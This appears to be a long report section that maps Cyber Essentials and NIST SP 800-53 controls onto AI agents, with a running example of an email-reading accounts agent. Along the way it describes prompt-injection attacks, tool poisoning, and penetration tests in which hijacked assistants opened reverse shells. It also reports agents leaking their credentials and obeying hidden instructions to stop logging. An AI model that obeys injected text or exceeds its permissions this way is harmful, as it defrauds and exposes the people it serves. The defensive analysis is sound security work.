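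The best counterargument to David C. is the improvement in Anthropic's figures. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of browsing attempts against its previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 3.70% against Opus 5. With both layers of safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic headline, but it also notes OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

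An agent that fails none of the 129 scenarios can still fail against real attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents will meet, zero failures would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 2%. They are not a random sample, because future attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. A zero in one setting also may not hold in another. According to VentureBeat, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

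OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports an improvement. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over all attacks by an automated attacker that OpenAI built, so the failure rate fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker, so the result is better evidence of resistance to similar attacks than to unfamiliar ones.

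Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of whether training on more attacks makes an agent safer. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against a small model and retrained it on the attacks that worked. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks then hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because they were known weak spots, so the absolute rates are high by design. They suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks.

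Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the weak spots. Good training can evidently reduce the risk a lot, but the number of attacks in a vendor's training set is poor evidence that the vendor's training has done so.

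Progress also varies between models on sale at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. The company's cheaper Haiku 5.5, meant for quick and repetitive work, largely matched its frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than the larger models on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). A vendor might sensibly choose a cheap model for sorting a mailbox, which is quick and repetitive work. The British firm would need to ask which model its agent uses and whether the published results include safeguards that the vendor has switched on.

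The evidence supports David C's practical conclusion more than his strongest wording. Training and safeguards have made successful attacks on the best systems rare, and a firm will benefit from choosing its model carefully. But Anthropic's probes and classifier also have to recognise attacks, so they can miss some. David C prefers fixed limits on what the system can do, because they hold even when the model has been fooled.

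### Documented cases

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, showed that the problem extends to widely used products. Copilot can read, summarise and sort a user's email, and the flaw allowed an attacker to extract information through it. Deruty told Clubic that defences have since adapted but the principle still holds. The discovery of a flaw shows that an attack was possible, which is weaker evidence than an investigation of a theft.

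Clubic also reports what may be a real attack. Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, described a firm that used agents to search its security logs for signs of intrusion. The logs included free-text fields from web requests. He said attackers used one of these fields to tell the agent to stop recording traffic from their address for ten minutes. The agent complied, the attackers went unnoticed, and they later used another hidden message to tell it to resume. Merveille does not name the firm, and his employer sells security products, so the account can't be treated as a confirmed incident, but it is technically plausible.

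Other reports from 2026 show growing interest from attackers but don't identify victims. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes demonstrations in which four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 published software components between July and October. These included skills, which are packages of ready-made instructions for agents. Of the skills flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or a related technique, and none ran malicious code on installation. The percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common such packages are overall. They suggest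 that some attackers now use text where they would once have needed malware.

Few cases have been confirmed, which may mean that attacks are still rare. Kasabji told IT Pro that memory poisoning remains mainly something researchers demonstrate. Attacks may also go unconfirmed because they leave little evidence. He says there may be no malware or stolen credentials to find. When the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, the British firm will find a valid sign-in, a permitted change to a record and a payment that its own staff made. Unless it has kept the original email and a record of the model's inputs and outputs, it will probably report an ordinary invoice fraud.

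## Accounts, authentication and permissions

Before the accounting package changes a supplier's bank details, it checks that the request comes from a valid account and that this account may edit supplier records. Cyber Essentials covers both checks under user access control. SP 800-53 divides them between two families, access control (AC) and identification and authentication (IA), and numbers each control so that security staff can refer to it by its number.

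| Cyber Essentials v3.3 | Related SP 800-53 controls | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unique credentials for each user | IA-2 (organisational users), IA-9 (services and applications) | An identity of its own, with a certificate or token that no other program uses |
| Multi-factor authentication (MFA), always for cloud services | Enhancements to IA-2 | A person authorises the agent using MFA, and the agent receives a short-lived token |
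| Separate accounts for administrative work | AC-5 (separation of duties), AC-6 (least privilege) | A separate agent identity that reads no outside content |
| Removal of accounts and special privileges that nobody needs | AC-2 (account management) | A register of agents, and credentials that expire |
| Access to only what the user's role requires | AC-3 (access enforcement), AC-6 | Limits on each tool and on the data it can change |

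Some of these measures work better for software than for people, because a program can easily handle a long random credential that changes every hour.

### Unique accounts

In NIST SP 800-53, control IA-2 covers staff and the programs that act for them, while IA-9 covers services and applications that must prove their identity before communicating with other systems. The firm's accounting agent has its own user accounts, so its changes appear in the records under its own name, and the firm can suspend it without locking out the finance manager.

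NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a common pattern in which users give their own personal and work credentials to agents. If the finance manager did this, the accounting package would attribute the agent's changes to the manager. The agent would also have all of the manager's permissions, including any permission to pay suppliers.

A separate account still needs a credential, and the quickest choice is an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. NIST points out that an API key doesn't verify who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. ASD's ACSC also warns against sharing one key among several agents, since a thief could then pose as any of them.

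Agents can also give their credentials away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* reports tests by the identity company Okta on agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. One agent, asked only to complete a form for a fictitious business, entered its whole store of passwords, keys and tokens in a visible field. Another handed over a token and then advised the researchers to revoke it. Okta sells identity controls, and these single episodes don't show how often such leaks happen. They still support the simple precaution of keeping credentials out of the model's context. For example, the program around the accounts agent can sign in to the accounting package without giving the model the password.

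Better credentials than a fixed key already exist. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several standards that might suit agents. One is SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, or "workloads". The infrastructure checks which program is running and issues it a certificate, which can expire within hours because the program can get a new one automatically.

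OAuth is a standard for giving one program limited access to another. To connect an agent to an email account, for example, the user signs in to the email service and approves a stated set of permissions. The service then issues the agent's program a token that carries those permissions. The program presents the token with each request and never receives the user's password.

An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it, so giving it a short life limits the damage from theft. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a private key that stays with the program. The program must sign its requests with that key, so a copied token is useless without it. Such credentials can largely prevent outsiders from posing as a firm's agent, but they do not affect what the agent does after reading a fraudulent email.

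### Multi-factor authentication and the cloud rule

Version 3.3 includes the rule that "authentication to cloud services must always use MFA", which causes difficulty for anyone who gives an agent an account. MFA combines two or more kinds of proof, typically something a person knows, such as a password, and something they have, such as a phone. The accounts agent signs in to two cloud services, and NCSC makes no exception for accounts that programs use, so the rule applies to the agent even though it has no phone to provide a second kind of proof.

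The firm could respond in several ways.

| Arrangement | Fit with the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program stores a password and the secret that generates one-time codes | Two factors at sign-in | A thief who copies the store gets both |
| The finance manager approves a phone prompt at every sign-in | Clear | The manager may start approving without looking |
| The manager signs in once with MFA and grants the agent a limited token | Clear for the grant, arguable for later requests | A stolen token works until it expires, unless DPoP or a similar method protects it |
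| The agent uses a certificate on a managed server | Arguable, since NCSC lists a managed device as an additional factor | Anyone who controls the server controls the agent |
| The firm switches MFA off for the agent's account | None | One stolen password is enough |

Storing both factors together satisfies the wording of a multi-factor requirement but defeats much of its purpose. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity verification, warns that an agent can satisfy all three classic authentication factors through legitimate delegation and then expand what it does. Phone prompts are also vulnerable, because attackers already exploit people's habit of approving them to make them go away. NIST expects agents that ask for approval too often to encourage the same habit.

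NCSC counts sign-in with FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, as MFA because "user authentication is performed", usually with a fingerprint or a PIN. A program that holds a passkey has no fingerprint, and a PIN stored beside the passkey adds very little protection, so passkeys are not an easy way to provide MFA for an AI agent.

The third arrangement in the table is probably the best for the British firm, with one change. The finance manager should sign in to the agent's account rather than their own, using a security key that the manager keeps. The manager can then authorise the agent's program to use that account through a token. This way, the agent keeps its separate identity, a person completes MFA, and the token can grant fewer permissions than a password would.

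Version 3.3 does not explain how a program should meet the cloud rule, so a firm should describe its arrangement to its certification body before the assessment and keep the reply. NCSC already expects applicants to agree the scope with that body in advance. An assessor should ask which cloud accounts belong to agents and how each one signs in, because a firm may think only of its staff when asked about MFA. If the firm has switched MFA off for an agent's account, nothing in version 3.3 supports treating the account as exempt because it is a service account. If the firm uses tokens, the assessor should ask who authorised them, whether that person used MFA, and when the tokens expire.

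### Administrator accounts and unused accounts

NCSC bans using administrative accounts for email and web browsing, so an agent that reads email or web pages should not have an administrative account. Assessors can use this as a quick test for agents.

A firm can break the rule without creating an administrative account for an agent. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 and found that the assistant typically runs with the privileges of whoever installed it. On computers that let the user run administrative commands without entering a password again, an attacker who hijacked the assistant could change users' passwords and keep control of the machine. An employee who installs such an assistant while logged in as an administrator gives an agent an administrative account without changing the firm's list of accounts.

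When an agent needs administrative powers, ASD's ACSC recommends just-in-time credentials, which the organisation issues for a specific high-impact action and withdraws afterwards. It also advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. Otherwise, an attacker who controls an agent with few permissions could have it request more.

NCSC's rule on removing unneeded accounts mentions users who leave, which doesn't apply to agents, so the firm has to choose other occasions to remove their accounts, such as the end of the vendor's contract. Removing accounts after a set period of inactivity also misses an agent that still runs every night for a purpose everyone has forgotten. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any agent or key that is not on it. A firm with one agent can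 keep the register in a spreadsheet. A company whose agents create sub-agents that last a few minutes needs software to manage the register, and Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and withdrawing identities across several systems.

When a firm closes an agent's account, it should also revoke the agent's tokens, because some services keep accepting tokens until they expire.

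Former employees' accounts pose a greater risk once an organisation uses agents. NIST warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials, which no longer belong to anyone, and use them to gain access that its own account lacks. Agents try many routes to a goal, so one could use a forgotten password in a shared folder even if no attacker is involved. Deleting former employees' accounts was already good practice, and it now also stops agents from using them.

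### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task needs. AC-6 applies this rule to users and to processes acting for them, and AC-3 requires the system to enforce whatever access the organisation has approved. Cyber Essentials is less exact, because NCSC gives limited access as an aim of user access control but lists specific duties only for removing special privileges. An assessor can easily check whether an administrator still needs administrative rights, but has little more than the general aim to apply to an ordinary account, such as the agent's account in the accounting package.

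The usual way to set permissions is to list what a job involves and grant access to match. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can do this for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". A firm can still identify some excessive access without predicting what the agent will do. For example, ASD's ACSC describes a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

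The accounts agent's access to mail is already fairly narrow, since it can read only one mailbox. But it can reply to any recipient, and the firm could limit replies to addresses in the supplier records. The agent's most dangerous permission lets it change any field in a supplier record, including the bank details.

Permission to edit bank details may not violate least privilege, because the finance manager told the agent to keep supplier records up to date and those records include bank details. The permission becomes excessive only if the manager narrows the task. If staff enter new bank details themselves, the agent no longer needs to edit that field. This adds little work because suppliers rarely change banks.

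Some accounting packages let an account edit either the whole record or none of it. With one of these, the firm could ask the vendor to rewrite the agent's tool so that it accepts only certain fields. This is weaker than a restriction inside the accounting package, because a thief who stole the agent's credential could bypass the tool. It would still stop the fraudulent email from changing any other field, even if the email completely misled the model.

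If the agent can still edit telephone numbers, the fraudster might adapt by first sending an email that gets it to change the supplier's number. A week later, the fraudster could ask the finance team to change the supplier's bank details, and a careful employee who called the number on record to confirm the request would reach the fraudster. The firm should therefore protect any field that its staff use to check a request, as well as the fields that determine where money is sent.

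AC-5, separation of duties, divides a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. The firm appears to do this already, because the agent edits records and a person makes payments, but the person takes the bank details from the record without checking them, so the money goes to whatever account the agent entered. The separation would become useful if someone confirmed each new account number with the supplier before the first payment to it.

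Dividing the work between several agents is less reliable. ASD's ACSC suggests separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", where the reader collects information and the actuator carries out changes. An attacker who steals the reader's credentials then cannot edit anything. But if the reader passes a fraudster's text to the actuator, the text may mislead both. ASD's ACSC also proposes that more than one agent approve actions with moderate stakes, but two agents running on the same model are much more likely than two human accountants to make the same mistake. Using different models may not help enough, since attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition often worked on other models too.

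### Acting for a user

An agent that works with a user's own credentials can do anything the user can do, and the systems it contacts can't distinguish it from the user. This arrangement, called impersonation, is convenient for an assistant on a laptop, but it is the one NIST most wants organisations to abandon.

An agent with its own account has its own permissions, and the records show which actions it took. However, people may get the agent to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the IT group and couldn't delete those logs directly, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete them, and it does.

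Delegation is meant to prevent this. The agent proves its own identity and also shows for whom it is acting, and the system allows an action only if both have permission. If *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *U* the set open to the user, the agent may carry out only the actions in both sets:

allowed actions = *A* ∩ *U*.

Under delegation, an agent can take only the actions that both the user's permissions (*U*) and its own permissions (*A*) allow. The system therefore refuses to let an insider who has no right to delete firewall logs do so through the agent, even though deletion is in *A*. Impersonation allows every action in *U*, and an independent account allows every action in *A*, so delegation can never allow more than either.

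The formula depends on knowing who the user is. In the accounts mailbox, each run begins with an email from outside the firm. If the agent acted for the sender, *U* would be empty, because suppliers have no rights in the accounting package, and the agent could not update a postal address. If it acts for the finance manager, *U* includes the bank details, and delegation removes none of the agent's permissions. Delegation works well when the possible attacker is the employee who gives the agent a task. It helps much less when the attacker's text arrives in material the agent reads for an honest employee, unless the system also lowers the agent's privileges according to the source of its input.

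### Why a hijacked agent passes the checks

ASD's ACSC gives an example in which an attacker uses a compromised tool to make a procurement agent alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation had made the attack easier. It gave the agent broad access because narrower access would have slowed the work down, and it reviewed the permissions only once, at installation. Over time, other agents came to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

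This example is hypothetical, and the attack begins with a compromised tool instead of an email. Still, it shows that ordinary access controls could correct all but one of the failures. The organisation could have denied the agent access to contracts, reviewed permissions again, or made the other agents verify what they received. But if the agent's job is to approve payments, it needs permission to do so, and an attacker who controls its decisions can use that permission.

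Suppose the British firm adopts much stronger controls than Cyber Essentials requires, but still lets the agent edit bank details. The agent signs in with a certificate issued an hour ago. It also supplies attestation, cryptographic proof that its code is unmodified. A central policy service checks every request before the accounting package accepts it.

The fraudster's email causes the model to request a change to the supplier's account number. Every check works correctly. The certificate is genuine and identifies the real agent, and the code is unmodified because the email changed only the model's input. The policy service allows the request because the finance manager gave the agent permission to edit supplier records.

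Authentication establishes which account sent a request, and authorisation establishes whether that account may make it. Neither establishes what prompted the request. This is usually tolerable with human users, since employees mostly decide for themselves what to request. Checking every request is still worthwhile. In another example from ASD's ACSC, a customer-support agent keeps relying on approvals from when it started up, and an attacker uses them to reach account-management functions. A new check could stop the attacker if the policy had been changed since the agent started.

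### What two penetration tests found

Eykholt and colleagues report penetration tests of real products, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses. Their first target was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub, a website for software projects. When a project's owner tags an issue (a written bug report), the assistant reads it, examines the code and suggests a fix.

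The testers acted as a contributor who could read the code and open issues but had no permission to change anything. They wrote reports with false error messages. When a report conflicted with the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. It could then edit its own copy of the code to match, which influenced the fix it proposed. The testers could also hide instructions inside an empty link, so the owner who tagged the issue saw a harmless report. In this way, the assistant used its own permissions on behalf of a contributor who lacked them.

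The assistant could also run commands from an approved list. The developers had excluded obviously dangerous ones, but the list included *find* and *sed*, common utilities for searching and editing files. Both can start other programs, so the assistant could run almost anything. The testers used this to take control of the environment that hosted the assistant, from which they could reach copies of other customers' repositories. A firm that lists an agent's tools by name may underestimate its access in the same way, because a name like "update supplier" sounds harmless but doesn't show which fields the tool can change.

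The second target was a platform where users build and publish their own agents. Its tools ran users' Python code with few restrictions, and the testers again reached the underlying environment. In one test, the model identified code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. Data from earlier sessions remained in storage, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

Eykholt and colleagues object to role-based access control because of these findings. In a role-based system, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "bug assistant" or "accounts clerk", and every account in that role receives them. The agent keeps the same permissions when it moves from one customer's bug report to another's. They recommend attribute-based access control, which also bases permissions on facts about the current request, such as who owns the repository. Such a rule could have prevented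 the assistant from opening one customer's files while it worked on another's issue. They also recommend mandatory access control, in which the operating system enforces limits even after malicious instructions have started to run.

ASD's ACSC, by contrast, recommends role-based identity management, but it also wants a fresh authorisation decision for each request, which narrows the disagreement. An organisation can use a role to set the outer limit of an agent's access and attributes to narrow it for a particular task.

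The tests are good evidence that broad permissions made successful attacks worse, but weaker evidence that attribute-based rules would help, because Eykholt and colleagues did not rebuild either product with such rules and attack it again. Their study of OpenClaw also shows that detailed permissions can be hard to use. OpenClaw has separate permissions for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which level takes precedence. Users may loosen them out of frustration or write a valid policy that does not express what they meant, and an audit can miss that kind of mistake. A firm of 40 people would probably gain more from a few simple restrictions, starting with the bank details.

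### NIST's project on agent identity

Booth and colleagues wrote their paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds and documents working examples of security technology. The paper, published in February 2026 with comments open until 2 April, requests advice and does not set requirements. Booth and colleagues ask, among other things, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how organisations should handle delegation, and which controls can limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. Besides the standards for credentials, they consider Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard that lets permissions change when an event occurs.

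The proposed project focuses on agents inside organisations that can control and observe them. Its possible uses include office assistants, security analysis and software development. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The accounts agent falls between these two groups, because the firm controls the agent's two accounts but the vendor runs the program. The vendor may not offer certificates or restricted tokens, so the firm should ask about both before it signs the contract.

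*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST drew on them for its August blog post, which argues that most current failures, such as shared credentials and excessive access, are old problems that existing standards can already reduce. In October, Harold Booth and three co-authors published a further post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

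Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST's ten tenets treat each agent as a separate, accountable identity that the organisation can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, so the model does not determine its own permissions. To prevent confused-deputy attacks, NIST combines delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules. This is more realistic than relying on identity alone, but rules that permit changes to bank details will also permit fraudulent changes. According to the article, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

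The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI. In mid-November 2026 the page still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The NCCoE has released a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback continuously. It plans to run laboratory demonstrations with commercial products and publish a practice guide with build details.

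## Firewalls, configuration, updates and malware protection

The other four Cyber Essentials controls apply more to devices and software than to user accounts. The accounts agent runs on its vendor's servers, so the vendor does most of the work of applying them. NCSC still holds the firm responsible for making sure the vendor has committed to the controls, in the contract or in a document the contract refers to, such as a security statement. The firm therefore needs to know which commitments would help an agent that reads email from strangers.

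### Inbound and outbound traffic

A firewall allows or blocks network connections according to their source, destination and type. NCSC wants outsiders to reach only secure and necessary services from the internet. Organisations must block unauthenticated inbound connections by default, and an authorised person must approve each inbound rule and record the business need for it. NCSC mentions that firewalls can also restrict outbound traffic, but version 3.3 does not generally require this. The nearest requirement, under malware protection, is that anti-malware software must prevent connections to malicious websites.

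This emphasis suits an office whose staff need to visit more websites than anyone could list in advance, but it suits the accounts agent less well. The agent's program opens a connection to the email service to fetch each email, so a rule against inbound connections does not affect the fraudster's message.

Limits on outbound connections matter most once an attacker has taken control of something inside the network. In both of their penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues used the agent to open a reverse shell, which is a connection from the compromised machine to the attacker's server through which the attacker can type commands. Blocking inbound traffic doesn't prevent this because the connection starts from the inside. Neither of the products tested restricted outbound connections enough to stop it.

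The usual remedy is default-deny egress, a policy under which the firewall blocks every outbound connection except those to approved destinations. The SP 800-53 control on boundary protection, SC-7, requires organisations to monitor and control communications at a system's external interfaces. An enhancement to it denies both inbound and outbound traffic by default, according to myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, a third-party copy of the text. NIST includes this enhancement in the moderate and high baselines, so a US agency with an agent on a moderate-impact system should already have outbound limits, whereas a British firm can hold Cyber Essentials without any. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC's interim advice on agents, published in August 2026, also recommends denying connections by default where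 possible.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) gives a detailed design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The agent may contact only the model provider, a gateway that handles all its tool requests, and the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The design identifies outside services by name because their addresses change. Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services can filter by name, but Amazon's built-in network policies cannot, so a vendor that uses Amazon's service has to add other software.

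Narasimha's sample policy lets the agent look up any domain name, which leaves a small gap. An attacker who controls a domain also controls the server that answers lookups for it, and can receive stolen data inside the requested name. A stricter policy would limit lookups to approved names. The design is a proposal, and Narasimha does not report how many attacks it stops.

### Sandboxes for agents that run code

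An outbound limit works best with a sandbox, which also restricts the files, credentials and system functions that a program can reach. Many developers use containers as sandboxes. A container gives a program its own view of files and networks, but the program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel may let hostile code escape.

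Narasimha recommends stronger isolation for code that an agent writes. One option, gVisor, puts a layer of software between the program and the kernel. Another, Kata Containers, runs the program in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Each session gets a new sandbox with no stored credentials and usually no external connections. These measures address several faults that Eykholt and colleagues found, including leftover data from earlier sessions and environment settings that revealed the addresses of internal services. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in the isolation software.

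The accounts agent does not run code, but its vendor should still use a sandbox, because the vendor runs agents for many customers and a flaw in its own program could expose all of them.

### Data that leaves through an approved service

Suppose a stranger emails the accounts agent and persuades it to reply with a list of the firm's suppliers and their bank details. Default-deny egress allows the reply, because the agent's program connects only to the approved email service, which then delivers the message to the stranger. Encryption usually hides the message from the firewall, and the connection looks the same as it would for any other reply.

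A rule against this has to cover the recipient or the content of the message. Narasimha's gateway checks the values the model passes to each tool, on the grounds that the harm often lies in these values and not in the choice of tool. If the firm limits replies to addresses in its supplier records, such a gateway could reject the message to the stranger. It would still allow a message to a real supplier whose mailbox a criminal has taken over. The gateway could also reject replies that contain bank account numbers, but an attacker might ask the model to write the digits as words.

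Monitoring would probably not reveal the theft either. NIST suggests looking for anomalies in outbound traffic, such as large file transfers, long connections and unusual protocols, but a list of 50 bank accounts is a smaller file than many invoices.

Other approved services create similar openings. If an attacker has an account with the same file-storage company as the firm, a firewall rule that allows the storage company's name also allows uploads to the attacker's account. The agent also has to send its context to the model provider to work. Narasimha counts this as a remaining risk and relies on contracts and on keeping sensitive data out of the context where possible. For the accounts agent, a lookup tool could return only the record of the supplier who wrote, without the bank details.

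### An agent's settings

The NCSC's second control, secure configuration, requires organisations to remove software and accounts they do not need, change default passwords and stop files from running automatically. Its counterpart in SP 800-53 is CM-7, least functionality, which limits a system to the capabilities the organisation has defined as essential. Both apply easily to an agent's tools, including the tool that lets the accounts agent edit bank details.

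An administrator configures ordinary software by choosing from settings the developer has defined, but much of an agent's behaviour depends on text and connections that people can change without modifying the program.

| Setting | A harmful change to the accounts agent | What the firm should record |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Someone deletes a line that forbids changes to bank details | Current text, author and approver |
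| Tool list | An upgrade adds a tool for making payments | Each tool, what it can change and why the agent needs it |
| Connectors | An outside provider rewrites the description of a tool | Provider, version and approved description |
| Memory | The agent saves a false note that a supplier has changed banks | The email or other source behind each note |
| Model | The vendor switches to a model that is easier to mislead | Model version and date of the change |

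Connectors need particular attention because outsiders may control them. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to an agent. Each server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the model uses this description, which enters its context along with the operator's instructions, to decide when and how to call them. An attacker who runs or compromises a server can hide instructions in the description, a technique called tool poisoning. The server's owner can also change the description after a customer has approved the connector.

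Narasimha's gateway guards against later changes to a tool's description by recording a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, when someone approves the tool. If the description changes, the hash changes too, and the gateway blocks the server until someone has reviewed it. This check is easy to run and fairly reliable, but it covers only the description. A malicious server could leave the description alone and put its instructions in the results it returns when the agent uses the tool.

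The standard lists require less record-keeping than this. NCSC calls asset management a core security function but does not make it a Cyber Essentials requirement. Control CM-8 in SP 800-53 requires an inventory of system components, and NIST suggests recording software owners and version numbers. But NIST defines components as hardware, software and firmware, so an agency could complete its inventory without listing an agent's instructions or memory. A separate control covers configuration settings, and an optional enhancement adds responses to unauthorised changes, such as alerting staff, restoring the old settings or, in extreme cases, halting the system. An organisation could reasonably apply this control to an agent's instructions and tool lists.

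Cyber Essentials requires an authorised person to approve every inbound firewall rule and write down the business need. This is a good model for tools and connectors, which the firm could approve and document in the same way. With four tools, this would take the finance manager perhaps an hour.

Memory is harder to manage because the agent changes it during normal work. Narasimha proposes storing the source and trust level of each entry, requiring review before anything from an untrusted source enters long-term memory, and keeping earlier versions so staff can undo a poisoning attack. Nearly everything the accounts agent remembers comes from outside emails, so reviewing it would take a lot of work. The firm might do better to limit the agent's memory to a few harmless facts, such as the date of the last message and the invoice it concerned.

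These records help little if the agent can edit its own settings. Eykholt and colleagues found that the open-source assistant OpenClaw could reach its own code, and that its main session ran outside a sandbox by default. In theory, a malicious instruction in a web page could lead it to turn off its security features. Settings therefore belong where the agent's account has no write access.

### Updates and weaknesses without a patch

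NCSC's 14-day deadline for critical and high-risk fixes also covers any vulnerability that scores 7 or more out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and any vulnerability for which the vendor gives no severity details. The related control in SP 800-53 is SI-2, on correcting flaws, which NIST expanded in August 2025.

An agent depends on a lot of conventional software, and the rule applies well to it. The program around the model, the connectors and the libraries they use can all have ordinary bugs. Researchers and vendors list known bugs publicly under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. One, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker run code on an OpenClaw user's computer after a single click. A firm that installs the fix promptly removes that danger, regardless of how it handles prompt injection.

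The rule also requires software to be "licensed and supported", which means a vendor has committed to regular fixes and says when they will end. Some small open-source agent projects may not make that commitment. A firm that installs such an agent on a computer within its certificate's scope may fail the requirement even if it applies every available update.

Eykholt and colleagues contrast the OpenClaw bug with the assistant's ability to alter its own configuration, which they consider inherent in its power to act as the user. Prompt injection presents the same difficulty. A vendor can close a particular route, for example by blocking one way of sending data out, and may assign it a CVE number, as happened with EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. But no vendor has released an update that makes a language model reliably separate instructions from data. NCSC's 14-day period starts when a fix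 is released, so it never starts for the general weakness. A firm can therefore install every update and pass this part of its assessment while its agent still follows instructions in emails.

NCSC requires organisations to remove software that no longer receives fixes, or move it to a separate part of the network with no traffic to or from the internet. The principle of isolating what an organisation cannot repair makes sense for agents too, but the accounts agent needs the internet to do its job. A firm can therefore apply the principle only partly, by reducing what the agent can read and change.

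Model updates need different treatment from patches. A vendor that replaces the model changes the part of the agent that decides how to respond to an email, so the same instructions may produce different actions. The new model may resist attacks much better than the old one, as Anthropic's Opus 5 did, or it may resist them less well, for example if the vendor has switched to a cheaper model.

NCSC wants automatic updates wherever possible, which is sensible for the software around the model, because a delay leaves a known vulnerability unpatched. For the model itself, the firm should ask the vendor for notice of updates and, if available, the option to stay on a fixed version for a few weeks. It could keep a set of perhaps 30 test emails, including several fraudulent ones, and run them through the new version with a copy of the supplier records. A test this small would miss rare failures,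 but it should show whether the agent has started to ignore an important instruction.

### Malware protection

Cyber Essentials offers two main options for protecting a device from malware. The first is anti-malware software, which must prevent malicious code from running. It compares files with signatures, which are patterns found in known malware, and many products also look for suspicious behaviour. SI-3, the corresponding control in SP 800-53, covers both kinds of detection. The second option is application allow-listing, which allows only approved programs with a valid digital signature to run.

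Allow-listing is generally stricter than scanning because it can stop a malicious program that nobody has seen before. But it is no better than scanning at stopping an email that asks the accounts agent to change a bank account, because the only programs that run are the agent and the accounting package, both of which the firm has approved. Filters that look for injected instructions in text are a separate kind of product, and Cyber Essentials does not require them.

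SC-18, the SP 800-53 control on mobile code, comes closer to describing the problem. NIST defines mobile code as any program, application or content that can travel across a network and execute on another system, for example inside an email or document. An injected instruction arguably fits, since it arrives in an email and causes a remote program to act. But NIST's examples are all conventional technologies, such as JavaScript, and its suggested safeguards include digital signatures from a trusted source and prompts before users open attachments. Suppliers don't sign their emails in this way, and an agent that had to ask before opening each message wouldn't save its user any time.

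NIST accepts that detection can fail and recommends other measures, including monitoring, to ensure that software performs only its intended functions. These measures would help if the accounts agent tried to delete files, but they would not help with the bank details, because updating supplier records is one of the agent's intended functions.

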